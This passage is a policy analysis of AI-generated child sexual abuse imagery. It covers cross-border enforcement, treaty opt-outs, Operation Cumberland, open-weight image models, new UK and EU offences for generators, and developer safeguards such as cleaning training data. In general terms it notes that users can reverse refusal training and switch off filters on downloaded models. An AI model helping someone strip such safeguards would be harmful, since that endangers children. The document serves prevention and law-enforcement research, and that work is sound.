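One argument for banning realistic images doesn't depend on how viewers behave. Lenaers argues that generated material is often indistinguishable from recordings of real abuse, so without a ban, collectors of real recordings could claim that the children in them were invented. The US government raised the same worry in *Anderegg*. This argument strongly supports Britain's rule on pseudo-photographs and India's "indistinguishable" definition, but it doesn't support banning cartoons, which people don't mistake for evidence of abuse.

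Artists' objections apply mainly to laws that cover drawings. In 2012, Sweden's Supreme Court acquitted Simon Lundström, a translator of Japanese comics, over 39 manga drawings. The judges agreed that the drawings were pornographic and showed children, but held that punishing him for 38 of them would restrict freedom of expression more than necessary, because nobody could confuse the figures with real children. They considered the remaining drawing realistic enough to fall under the law, but excused him because he had a professional reason to own it. Japan could follow the same approach and ban photorealistic images but not manga, which would answer much of the opposition that publishers raised in 2013.

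The privacy objection is harder to answer, because it applies to realistic images too. The Canadian judges thought that punishing people for something they created alone and showed to nobody came close to punishing thought, and the drafters of the EU's exception evidently found this partly persuasive. The objection was strongest when private creation meant a diary or a sketchbook. A generator can now fill a hard drive with images that look like records of crimes, and if the files leak, or police seize the computer for another reason, analysts may have to search for every child in them. This burden on real investigations is a better reason to narrow the exception than speculation about how the images affect their owner. It supports a modest offence for realistic images, but it is hard to see how it could justify a starting point of five years in prison for a single picture that nobody else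 has seen.

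## How a case crosses borders

In 2025, 77% of reports to the CyberTipline concerned users outside the United States and 9% concerned users inside it. NCMEC could not determine a location for the other 14%. It refers reports to police in 170 countries and territories. These police often need evidence from companies in other countries, where the law may treat the same generated image differently.

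### From the upload to the child

In a hypothetical case, a man in England uses software to turn a holiday photograph of a nine-year-old Australian girl into an abuse image. He posts it on an American social network and keeps a copy with a hosting company in Japan.

The social network finds the picture and reports it. NCMEC sees that the upload came through a British internet provider and refers the report to the National Crime Agency, using a case management tool that foreign police can use in eight languages. Interpol relays reports to some countries where NCMEC has no direct police contact, and Europol, the EU's police agency, passes them on to some member states.

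British officers can get the man's name from his internet provider. They have to get his private messages from the social network, and US law generally bars American companies from giving the content of messages to foreign police without an American warrant. The traditional solution is mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to collect evidence. Lawyers at the US Department of Justice turn the request into a warrant application, and a judge decides whether the facts show probable cause. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama put the average wait at about ten months.

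Under a data access agreement with the United States, in force since October 2022, British authorities can get data faster by sending an order straight to a US company if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. Australia has had a similar agreement since January 2024. Within the EU, a regulation that applies from August 2026 lets authorities in one state order a company in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

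The copy in Japan needs a separate request. The IWF can pass the copy's address to a Japanese hotline through INHOPE, which links 50 hotlines on six continents. The Japanese hotline checks the picture against Japanese law before asking for its removal. NCMEC also notifies hosting companies directly. It sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove the material. That average presumably leaves out files that stayed up, which NCMEC lists separately.

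Meanwhile, British police can share the picture through Interpol's image database, where Australian investigators may recognise the girl or her surroundings. The steps differ in how long they take and in whose law has to treat the picture as criminal:

| Step | Instrument | Typical time | Where the conduct must be illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report reaches police abroad | NCMEC referral, sometimes through Europol or Interpol | No average known | The country that receives it, or police there cannot act |
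| Police get messages from a US company | Mutual legal assistance | About ten months in 2013 | Both countries, if a search warrant is needed |
| The same | Data access agreement | No average known | The requesting country |
| Police get data within the EU | Production order | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | The ordering state, and sometimes the other state too |
| Host removes the file | Hotline or NCMEC notice | 2.6 days for NCMEC notices | The host's country, unless the host's own rules ban the file |

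### When the child is invented

Suppose instead that the man generated a realistic picture of a girl who does not exist. This is still a crime in England, but British police may have trouble getting help abroad. Dual criminality, the rule that one state helps another only if the conduct is a crime in both, applies mainly to searches, seizures and extradition.

Japan is the clearest obstacle. Its child pornography law requires a real child, so a British request to search the Japanese server could fail if the man only stored the picture there. If he published it, Japanese obscenity law might provide an equivalent offence. A request over the altered photograph of the Australian girl could also run into difficulty, because Japanese prosecutors have doubted that the child pornography law covers a real face on an invented body.

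US law hinders foreign investigations less than the *Anderegg* ruling suggests. A US judge can issue a search warrant for a foreign case only if the same conduct would carry more than a year in prison under federal or state law. Possessing an obscene image of an invented child still meets that test in principle, since the Seventh Circuit held the federal offence unconstitutional only as applied to private possession. A milder image, such as one showing a sexual pose, may not be obscene and so may fail the test. Most of the AI-generated still images that the IWF recorded in 2025 were of this milder kind.

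A realistic picture may give a judge probable cause to believe that the child is real, so investigators can get a warrant before anyone knows how the picture was made. The legal gap matters most when investigators already know that the picture is synthetic, perhaps because they have found the user's saved prompts.

The data access agreement avoids the dual criminality test, but Britain must get American permission before using the data as evidence in a prosecution that raises US concerns about free speech. A case about images of an invented child could raise those concerns. A refusal seems unlikely, though, because the US government argued in *Anderegg* that people have no right to keep such images.

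The EU regulation also largely removes the dual criminality test for child abuse imagery, but only if the ordering state's maximum sentence is at least three years. The 2011 directive requires states to set a maximum of at least one year for possession, so a state whose maximum is below three years could still have its order refused.

If the user lived in Japan and the platform were American, the case could stop at the referral. The company would report the picture and NCMEC would send the report to Japanese police, who would have no offence to investigate if the user had kept the picture to himself. A German user could be in the same position if the invented child looked 16. Either referral could still be worth sending, because the account might also contain photographs of real abuse.

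Where local law does not help, removal depends on the host's own rules. A company can delete a lawful image because its terms of service forbid it. NCMEC already relies on this, since its notices also cover pictures of identified victims that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, which helps survivors like Olivia. A host that accepts any content its local law allows can refuse a notice, and a foreign hotline cannot overrule it.

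Shared lists also have to deal with differences in national law. Interpol's list of the worst abuse sites, which internet providers in several countries use for blocking, includes only sites showing real children and expressly excludes those that contain only computer-generated, altered or drawn images. This makes the list acceptable to governments with very different laws. An international hash list could instead label each entry with the laws it breaks, so that a British company could block a picture that a Japanese one was free to ignore. A global platform could block everything on the list under its own rules, but police would still need to know which images were illegal in their country.

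The IWF warns that offenders can exploit gaps between national laws and that platforms face different obligations in different countries. The second problem is probably more common, because few people who generate images at home are likely to choose their country for its criminal laws, while every large platform operates under the criminal laws of dozens of countries.

### Delays that have nothing to do with AI

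Many cross-border cases fail for reasons that would apply equally to cases of photographed abuse or bank fraud. Reports with too little detail and police backlogs delay cases abroad as they do at home. Internet providers delete connection records before police ask for them, and a report may go to one country when other offenders or victims are elsewhere.

Suspects are also hard to move across borders. Portugal told the other parties to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime that it would not extradite its own nationals, and Costa Rica declared that it would not extradite Costa Ricans on its territory. Canada and New Zealand reserved the right not to prosecute some offences their citizens commit abroad.

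A new law on generated images would not solve any of these problems. Faster access to data would help in all of these cases, including those involving real abuse, so it would probably do more for children than harmonising the law on generated images. But the two reforms don't draw on the same resources, and only harmonisation helps when a state refuses assistance because the image is lawful there.

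### Why the treaties leave the gap open

The Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, has 82 parties. Article 9 requires them to criminalise child pornography, and Article 9(2)(c) includes "realistic images" representing a minor. But Article 9(4) lets a state opt out of that part and of the duty to punish possession. Making an image is an offence under the convention only if the person means to distribute it through a computer system.

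| Treaty | Optional clause | States that use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention (2001) | Article 9(4): a state need not cover realistic images | Andorra, Argentina, Chile, Japan (partly), Peru, Sri Lanka, UK, and US where its Constitution requires | In force, 82 parties |
| Lanzarote Convention (2007) | Article 20(3): a state need not punish making or possessing realistic images of a child who does not exist | Germany, Hungary, Russia | In force, 48 parties |
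| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Article 14(3): a state may limit the offence to material showing an "existing person" | Not yet known | Not in force, 3 of 40 ratifications |

*Convention on Cybercrime*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, gives states' reasons for opting out. Peru said that its law protects the sexual freedom of minors and that these images involve no minor. Britain said in 2011 that Scotland had no offence covering a realistic image unless it was, or was derived from, a photograph of a real person. Iceland withdrew its reservation in 2012, so a state can drop its opt-out without renegotiating the treaty.

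A state's reservation is a poor guide to whether it will help. Britain's reservation covers the whole country, although English law punishes realistic synthetic images severely. Dual criminality depends on the law in force when the request arrives. Six of the eight states that opted out on realistic images also reserved the right to refuse to preserve data in some cases that lack dual criminality. Preservation is an emergency measure that stops a company from deleting records while the formal request is on its way, so a refusal can destroy the case before a court considers it.

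The Lanzarote Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty against the sexual abuse of children, has a narrower exemption, which covers making and possessing images of a child who does not exist but not distributing them. In a 2015 explanation quoted in the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Convention on the Protection of Children against Sexual Exploitation*, Germany wrote that simulated material made without intent to distribute has no sufficient connection to a "legally protected interest" when no real child is involved, and that realistic images may also lack that connection. Producing a convincing image still took skill at the time.

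No state uses the exemption under both treaties. Germany and Hungary opted out under the Lanzarote Convention but not on realistic images under the Budapest Convention. Germany's position under Budapest is hard to reconcile with its decision not to punish possession of realistic images of invented 16-year-olds. Governments evidently did not treat the two treaties as one system, and nobody has made them align their positions.

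The UN convention makes the same compromise less visibly. Under Article 14(3), a state can exclude images of invented children through its national law without filing a reservation, so other governments may not find out until they ask for help. The convention also lets a state decline assistance if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. The treaty sets a minimum, and any state may punish more, so *The New UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens the Door to Child Pornography*, from the conservative advocacy group C-Fam, goes too far in claiming that it "legalizes child pornography". But the group is right that the minimum can exclude virtual images.

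The convention is a long way from taking effect. As of 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it, and the United States had not signed, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Qatar does not consider itself bound by Article 14, which covers child abuse material, or by Articles 15 and 16. Qatar says these articles conflict with Islamic law, its own legislation and its values.

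Governments are already discussing an additional protocol, and a UN meeting is due in January. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe proposals from Russia and China that would reach far beyond child protection. Russia's proposal includes extremism, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and the EU wants actual gaps assessed first.

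That caution is sensible, because a protocol that criminalised the "criminal use of AI" in general would give authoritarian governments a new basis for demanding other countries' data. The gap on images of invented children is at least specific and documented. Closing it needs no new category of AI crime, since the existing definitions already cover these images and states would only have to give up their options to exclude them. Russia could begin by withdrawing its reservation under Lanzarote, but Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* reports that Russia is preparing to ratify the UN convention with reservations too.

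### Operation Cumberland

The largest test of cross-border policing of fully AI-generated abuse images began in Denmark. In November 2024, Danish police arrested a man who made such images and distributed them on an online platform he ran. Users around the world paid a symbolic sum for a password. On 26 February 2025, police in several countries made most of the resulting arrests at the same time.

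Europol, which coordinated the operation, announced 273 identified suspects, 25 arrests and 33 house searches, according to Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Police seized 173 devices. Nineteen countries took part, including Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, as Free Malaysia Today's *Europol says 25 arrested over AI-generated child sex content* (2025) reported. Two of the arrests were in Spain. Another was in Banja Luka, Bosnia and Herzegovina, where local police acted on information from Europol, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*.

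Europol called the case "exceptionally challenging for investigators" and gave missing national laws as a main reason. In its statement, reprinted in Albanian Daily News' *25 Arrested in Global Hit Against AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Europol did not say which countries lacked a law or how many suspects escaped arrest as a result. On paper, the subscribers should have been punishable in most of the EU, because the 2011 directive's private-use exception protects only people who produce such images. Some states may not have fully written the directive into national law, or Europol may have meant that few had an offence specific to AI.

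The Australian part of the case went more smoothly. Danish police alerted Australia's centre for countering child exploitation, and Australian police charged two alleged subscribers with possession, according to *Operation Cumberland* (Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce, 2025). Australian law covers images of invented children, so investigators did not have to prove that anyone in the pictures was real. The facts were also unusually favourable because the platform's operator sold access, which is a crime almost everywhere, and his customer records led police to the buyers. Police would have no such records for someone who generates images at home for his own use.

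The 9% arrest rate is not evidence of a legal gap. The rate was only 6% in Operation Stream, a German-led investigation of a streaming site that carried recordings of real abuse, although the law on such recordings is much more uniform. When Europol announced the results a few weeks later, German and Dutch authorities had seized the site's server, and police in more than 35 countries had identified 1,393 suspects, arrested 79 and protected 39 children. Both rates are based on early counts, and in both operations police had to prioritise.

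Operation Stream is a good example of successful cooperation. Police in one country traced the site, officers in two countries shut down its server, and investigators elsewhere used its user data to reach suspects, some of whom were abusing children themselves. The operation helped protect 39 children, which is a reason not to let cases about wholly synthetic images displace this work unless the suspect may also have access to a child.

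No public tally of convictions from Cumberland is known. LBC's *25 arrested as part of global crackdown on AI-generated child sex abuse* quotes Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, as saying that the growing volume of material makes it harder to identify offenders or victims and that police will need new methods. EU negotiators did not agree on the replacement directive until sixteen months after the arrests.

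### Acting against a service abroad

Regulators can sometimes act against a foreign nudify service without waiting for a criminal case. In September 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, formally warned a UK-based company that ran some of the most popular nudify services. The services drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia and had featured in cases involving school pupils. The company risked a fine of up to A$49.5 million if it continued to break Australian safety rules. By late November it had blocked Australian users.

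The regulator only had to claim authority over a service that Australians were using, without extraditing anybody or showing that the company had broken British law. The company decided that leaving the market was easier than complying. This was quicker than mutual legal assistance usually is, but the services stayed open to users elsewhere, and a location-based block does not stop everyone.

The method works best against a company with a known address and assets to lose. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered a nudify operator registered in the British Virgin Islands to stop processing Italian users' data. Such an operator may have no assets in Italy to seize, so the authority may have to rely on internet providers, payment companies and app stores that do business there. These companies can cut off the operator's customers and income even when nobody can find its owner.

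## What publicly released models do to enforcement

Regulators can pressure a nudify service because a company runs it and takes payment. An open-weight model has no operator once people have downloaded it. Police who want to know what a copy has produced have to find the computer it runs on.

### What investigators lose

The provider of a hosted model can give police records that nobody holds when a model runs on a private computer.

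| What police want to know | Hosted model | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the image | Account details, IP address, sometimes a payment record | Nothing, until another lead points to a suspect |
| What the person asked for | The logged request and any uploaded photograph | Whatever is still on the computer |
| Whether there are other victims | The provider can search the account's history | Police can search only the devices they seize |
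| How to stop more images | The provider closes the account or changes the model | Police seize one computer, and other copies keep working |

Developers cannot recall a released model. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that once someone has downloaded a model, no central authority can restrict its use. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted an early open image model from the main site that hosted it, but other people already had copies and soon posted them.

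Add-on files make this worse because they are small enough to share as easily as photographs. IWF says they turn one instance of abuse into "a renewable, tradeable commodity". After police arrest someone for sharing an add-on file trained on a victim like Olivia, everyone who received it can go on making new images of her, whereas people who received photographs have only those photographs. Investigators who find such a file have a strong reason to trace the other recipients, but the file contains no list of them. IWF analysts can sometimes read captions or the names of training pictures from a file, which may help to identify the child or the person who trained it, but many files contain no such information.

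People who generate images at home still get caught, usually when they share them, as in the Anderegg case and Operation Cumberland. Once police have the computer, the evidence can be better than when the images were made on a hosted service, because the model, saved prompts and images are in one place and police don't have to ask a foreign company for logs it may have deleted.

A new British border check for CSAM still depends on known files. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller is carrying CSAM can require the person to unlock a phone or laptop. Software then takes about 15 seconds to check the device against the national police database of abuse images. It recognises only files in that database, so it would not flag a computer that held only a model and its new output.

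### What the counts can measure

In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on one dark web forum. Some reproduced the faces of identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers or young sports stars, and others were built to show particular kinds of abuse. The Home Office factsheet mentions a separate IWF discovery, an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims. The two counts may overlap, so they can't be added together. Neither count measures how many people downloaded the models. The IWF found that some discussions where members shared models had tens of thousands of views, but one person can view a page many times without downloading anything.

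The largest count of models made in the likeness of real people mostly covers adults. In 2025, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 such models on two mainstream hosting sites. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, an average of about 430 times each, and 96% of the models depicted women. Some likeness models have harmless uses, such as parody, and a few celebrity models may account for many of the downloads. Still, the figures show how widely these files spread when a site makes them easy to find. The researchers did not set out to count models of children, which people are less likely to advertise openly.

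Some offenders avoid hosted models because they fear being traced. IWF analysts have seen members of dark web forums warn one another that hosted services keep data that could identify them, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use one. This is good evidence that logging deters cautious offenders, but weaker evidence about offenders in general, because these few communities care unusually strongly about anonymity. The bans also suggest that some members were using hosted tools anyway.

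NCMEC's figures show that many people misuse hosted services. Its 2025 total includes about 182,000 reports of people using AI on abuse files or trying to generate new ones, and most of these probably came from hosted services. The ratio of these reports to the number of models on a forum would be meaningless, because a report records something a company detected, while a model may produce no images or 100,000.

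Neither dataset can measure private use, because companies and analysts can count only what they see. The data can also mislead when offenders switch tools. If better safeguards drove them from hosted services to home computers, NCMEC would receive fewer reports and the problem would seem to shrink.

Data from seized computers would give a better estimate. Police already search the devices of people they suspect of ordinary abuse-image offences, and could record how many hold an image model, an add-on file or generated material. The figure would cover only suspects whom police had caught, who may be less careful than others. But most of them would have been caught for reasons unrelated to where they generated images, so the sample would include people who run models on their own computers, whom no AI company could report. No police force is known to publish such a figure.

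### Hosting sites and payment companies

Most people find models through ordinary websites that store the files, describe them and let users search. These sites can remove a model, and they depend on other companies for payments and internet services.

In May 2025, one of the largest sites for sharing image models banned models made to depict real people, including those not intended for sexual images. Payment companies had objected to some of its content, and its card processor stopped serving it that month. The ban removed thousands of models from the place where most users looked for them. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to another large hosting site.

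The removal was still worthwhile. A casual user who wants a fake of a classmate is less likely to find a file that is no longer in the main catalogue, and the second site can remove it too. Determined collectors are barely affected, because they keep their own copies and trade them elsewhere. Payment pressure similarly works on businesses that want card payments, but not on sellers who take cryptocurrency or people who share files for free.

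Nudify apps are more vulnerable to enforcement than publicly released models because they need paying customers. In 2025 the publication Indicator found that 85 nudify sites together drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month and may have earned up to $36 million a year. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery services for 62 of the sites, and 54 let users sign in with a Google account. In August 2025, 47 US state and territorial attorneys general urged search engines and payment companies to do more against such services.

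Payment companies are private businesses that are not accountable to voters and need not explain a refusal. They often find it easier to drop a whole category of adult content than to judge individual cases, so people who make lawful material can lose their income with no means of appeal. A court order against a named service is slower than relying on payment companies, but fairer. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites under California's unfair competition law, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California.

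### Laws aimed at the tools

Until recently, legislators regulated the images but not the software used to make them. In Britain, possessing or sharing a model trained on images of a child's abuse was not in itself an offence, though using it to make an abuse image was. Britain and the EU have now passed or agreed laws on the tools.

| Law | What it covers | Acts it punishes | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
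|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK image-generator offence | Anything made or adapted to create child abuse images | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering | 5 years in prison | Passed, no start date known |
| UK nudification offence | Generators of fake intimate images | Making, adapting, supplying, offering | 3 years in prison | In force in England and Wales since 29 June |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Nudify apps and AI-generated CSAM | Mainly offering or using banned systems commercially | Fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Applies since 2 December |
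| Replacement EU directive on child sexual abuse | AI systems intended to produce abuse material | Designing and distributing, possibly more | Set by each state above a minimum | Agreed in June, not known to be adopted |
| US federal law | No offence aimed at such tools | – | – | Proposals only |

The image-generator offence is in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and other sections create versions for Scotland and Northern Ireland. It applies to a "thing", which includes a program, electronic information or a service. The government added services while the bill was in the House of Lords. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces a speech in which the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones argued that cloud providers could otherwise use a loophole to avoid liability.

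People accused of possessing a generator have a defence if they can prove that somebody sent it to them unrequested and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People accused of possessing or supplying one also have a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Police, intelligence agencies and Ofcom have defences for their work. The government can authorise other organisations to hold generators for testing. Amendments described in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) extended this power to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

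In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Act's offence also covers tools for making cartoons and other non-photographic prohibited images, while in Scotland it covers only tools for making images that look like photographs. Ministers had not made the regulations needed to bring the offence into force by late August 2026, and no start date is known. Until they do, supplying a model is not an offence under this law.

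The five-year maximum is the same as for possessing an abuse image in England, and half the maximum for making one. That seems too low for someone who supplies a victim's likeness to hundreds of people. Prosecutors could instead charge the supplier with assisting the recipients' later offences, which carries the higher maximum, but they would have to prove more about what the supplier believed would happen.

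The nudification offence, in section 99 of the same Act, came into force first, and in October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it. The offence does not cover people who only possess or use such a tool. The legal definition of a fake intimate image requires the person shown to appear to be an adult. Most nudify apps work on photographs of anyone, so the offence should help teenagers too, but a tool that produced only images of children would not be covered until the other offence comes into force.

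An amendment passed in 2026 added the EU ban to the AI Act, which regulates products and their commercial use. The Commission announced in December that the ban had started to apply. The Act exempts much open-source software from its other rules but not from its bans, so a developer cannot avoid the bans by giving an app away. The ban will do little about generation at home, because the Act's duties on users don't apply to purely personal activity. The Act also regulates AI systems, and its preamble treats a model on its own as a component of a system, so a website that posts an add-on file without an app could argue that it has not supplied a banned system.

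That gap makes the replacement directive more important. The IWF says the proposal would criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing, distributing or offering a model designed to produce CSAM. If the final text includes possession, police in every member state could act on finding such a model on a computer, without having to prove that the owner had used it.

The United States has no federal offence aimed at these tools. The STOP CSAM Act, which senators reintroduced in May 2025, would increase the liability of companies that host, store or promote CSAM. According to IWF, fines would reach up to $1 million per incident, or $5 million if a child is harmed. It is unclear whether an add-on file would count as CSAM under the bill. Federal law already defines a visual depiction to include stored data that can be converted into an image, and a prosecutor could argue that a file trained on one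 child's abuse fits that definition. The defence would reply that the file contains no particular picture and produces nothing without a separate model and a user's instructions. A law that named such files would be clearer, although a ban on tools for making images of invented children would face the First Amendment problems identified in *Free Speech Coalition*.

A Minnesota bill introduced in 2025 proposed civil penalties of up to $500,000 for companies whose services create fake nudes. Such a penalty can matter to a company with American customers and bank accounts, but not to an anonymous uploader.

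### Where the new offences are hard to apply

The British offence depends on the words "made or adapted for use". English law has used nearly the same phrase since 1953 to define an offensive weapon. The phrase covers a flick knife but not an ordinary kitchen knife, which can kill but is not made to injure people. The weapons law also covers ordinary objects that the carrier intends to use as weapons, but the image-generator offence has no equivalent category. A person who downloads a general model intending to make abuse images with it therefore does not commit this offence, though generating the first image would be a crime.

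The offence targets people who optimise models specifically for abuse imagery, and the Home Office says it will not criminalise ordinary developers. An add-on file trained on abuse recordings is an easy case. A general model adapted to produce adult pornography is a much harder case, because it may also be able to produce abuse images even though its maker never wanted that. A file that reproduces a child actor's face may be harmless by itself and become part of abuse only when a user combines it with a pornographic model.

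In these cases the evidence of purpose will usually have to come from outside the file, such as the name the supplier gave it, the sample images posted with it, the forum where it appeared, or messages between buyer and seller. Prosecutors should have little trouble proving purpose for the 202 models on the forum that IWF examined. The same likeness file on a mainstream site, with a description that mentions only portraits, might not support a conviction.

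The nudification offence deals with purpose more clearly, because it applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant supplied the tool for generating fake intimate images. Calling an app "entertainment" would not help if its advertisements promised to undress people. A defendant has a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. That should protect a company whose photo editor refuses most such requests and occasionally fails. The defence is harder to prove for someone who releases an open model, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody yet knows which steps a court would consider reasonable in that case.

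Both British offences apply to UK nationals and UK companies that act abroad, even where local law permits the conduct, but they don't give Britain the same reach over a foreign site. Prosecutors could argue that the site supplies a file in England whenever somebody there downloads it, but they would still have to find the owners and bring them to court. Internet hosts are also exempt if they did not know what a user had uploaded and remove it promptly once they know. A cooperative host that receives a notice from the IWF should therefore face a clear choice between removing the model and risking prosecution.

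Ofcom can fine services with UK users that ignore such notices, and can ask a court to order payment companies or internet providers to cut them off. In July 2025 the hosting site that had banned models of real people blocked British users, citing the burden of the Online Safety Act. This made the site harder to reach from Britain, but every file stayed available elsewhere.

Hash matching may work better for models than for the images they produce. Websites usually store model files unchanged, so a cryptographic hash can recognise exact copies. People also copy popular models many times, so duplicates make up a larger share of model files than of generated images. Hosting sites that shared hashes of confirmed abuse models could block those files at upload without opening them.

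A list of model hashes would miss altered copies, because there is no standard perceptual hash for matching models that behave alike. Confirming that a model belongs on the list is also harder than confirming that a picture does. An analyst may have to rely on the model's description or run the model, and running it could create new abuse images. In Britain an organisation would need legal protection to run it, which the authorised testing scheme might provide. The list would be incomplete but still useful, because blocking one file can prevent an unlimited number of images.

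### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release argue that it spreads control over an important technology. A small company can build on a released model without depending on a large competitor, and a university can study exactly how it works. Open release also helps outsiders find faults. Researchers found links to abuse images in LAION-5B because the dataset was public, whereas the makers of most commercial models keep their training data private.

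Hotlines and police forces cannot send abuse images to an ordinary commercial service, so they need models they can run on isolated machines, as the Polish researchers at NASK did with their classifiers. A ban broad enough to stop offenders from running models at home could also take those models away from hotlines and police.

Openly releasing image models does more harm than many supporters of open release acknowledge. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people could already do with existing technology. For sexual fakes, the added risk is hard to deny. People could already make fakes with photo-editing software, but each one took skill and time, while a downloaded generator can make thousands. Hosted models are also fast, but their providers can report users. In the same year, the US National Telecommunications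 and Information Administration recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them, while acknowledging that people already used them to make abuse imagery.

For still images, a ban on releasing models publicly would come too late to remove the capability, because people have kept copies of realistic models. For video, new releases still matter. IWF's count of AI videos jumped in the year when many more open video models became available, and IWF says the delay before open models catch up with commercial ones is shrinking. Refusing to release the next video model would protect children only if other developers, including those in other countries, refused too. A general ban is therefore a poor choice, but that does not justify releasing every new model without conditions.

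One proposal short of a ban is to give access only to researchers who register, which would preserve much of the scientific benefit. Its main weakness is leaks. Meta released its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly. Registration can delay a model's spread and may identify who leaked it, but it can't guarantee control.

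Another option is to make developers assess the risk before release. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed duties on AI companies that Ofcom or the National Crime Agency would enforce, partly because of the misuse of open models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). An amendment in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers would have required providers of general-purpose models to assess the risk that people could use them to create abuse images. The government's scheme allows authorised testing but does not require it.

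A mandatory assessment would be a small burden compared with the cost of training a large model, and regulators could exempt models that don't produce images. It would work best before the weights are public, while the developer can still clean the training data or cancel the release. Users may alter a model after it passes, so the test should also measure how easily they can do so. A developer who skipped the test or ignored a bad result could then be liable for the foreseeable harm. Developers who took reasonable precautions should not be liable for every later misuse, because few small developers would accept that risk.

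Hosting sites could also keep records of who uploads models, ask for evidence of consent before accepting a real person's likeness, and refuse any likeness of a child. Uploader records would restore part of the trail that investigators lose, though they would be less useful if the uploader gave a false name. Recording every download would help police more, but it would also put thousands of researchers and hobbyists under surveillance to find a few offenders. A sensible compromise would be to delete download records after a short time unless a hotline confirms that the file was made for abuse.

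## Which developer safeguards work, and which survive release

A developer decides what a model learns before anyone uses it. The provider of a hosted model can also check every request, but a developer who publishes the weights gives up that ability.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | After people download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing known abuse images from training data | Learning directly from recorded abuse | The gap remains, but users can train on their own files |
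| Removing children or sexual content from training data | Combining the two in a new image | Further training can fill the gap |
| Training the model to refuse | Plain requests | Users can reverse the training |
| Testing before release | Publication of a model that fails | Results cannot change existing copies |
| Filtering requests | Requests that a filter recognises | Works only if the user leaves it on |
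| Scanning uploads and outputs | Known abuse files and pictures that a classifier recognises | Works only if the user leaves it on |
| Reporting and banning users | Repeated attempts | Nobody is watching |

### Cleaning the training data

LAION-5B is the best-documented case of abuse images in training data. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022 as a list of links to five billion captioned images on the web. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that LAION had tried to exclude abuse images by checking hashes and searching captions for keywords. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of leading to CSAM, and outside checks confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION withdrew the collection and, in August 2024, released a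 cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF, its Canadian counterpart and the Stanford researchers.

Fewer than one entry in a million was a suspected abuse image, so a developer could easily miss them. Thiel's count was probably too low, because many links had stopped working and hash lists contain only known images. Models already trained on the old collection kept whatever they had learned from it.

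Cleaning training data is still worthwhile, because a model that was never trained on recordings of people like Olivia keeps that advantage after release. False matches do little harm at this stage, because a developer loses almost nothing by wrongly removing a picture. Amazon's over-inclusive scan of its training data caused trouble only because the company reported the matches before anyone had checked them.

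### Keeping children apart from sexual content

A model may be able to combine lawful pictures of children with adult pornography, so Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend that developers remove images of children from training data that includes adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested that advice by training image models from scratch, with and without pictures of children.

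The researchers couldn't lawfully ask the models for abuse images, so they asked for a child wearing glasses. Glasses stood in for sexual content as something the model had to combine with a child, and they can make a face harder to recognise. Paid raters then judged whether each picture matched the request.

The best of more than 20 methods for detecting children in captioned pictures caught 94% of the pictures with children, but it also flagged 35% of those without. The researchers used it to filter two collections, which removed about 27% of each.

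| | Smaller collection | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Pictures of children left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Average apparent age without filtering | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Average apparent age with filtering | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |
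| Average apparent age after filtering and further training | 11.3 years | 9.9 years |

If a proportion *r* of a model's pictures succeed, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The filtered model needed 12 attempts for a 95% chance, so about 23% of its pictures showed a child wearing glasses. It would need 3,000 attempts for the same chance if the proportion fell to one in a thousand. The provider of a hosted model could notice an account making thousands of failed attempts, but nobody counts attempts on a private computer.

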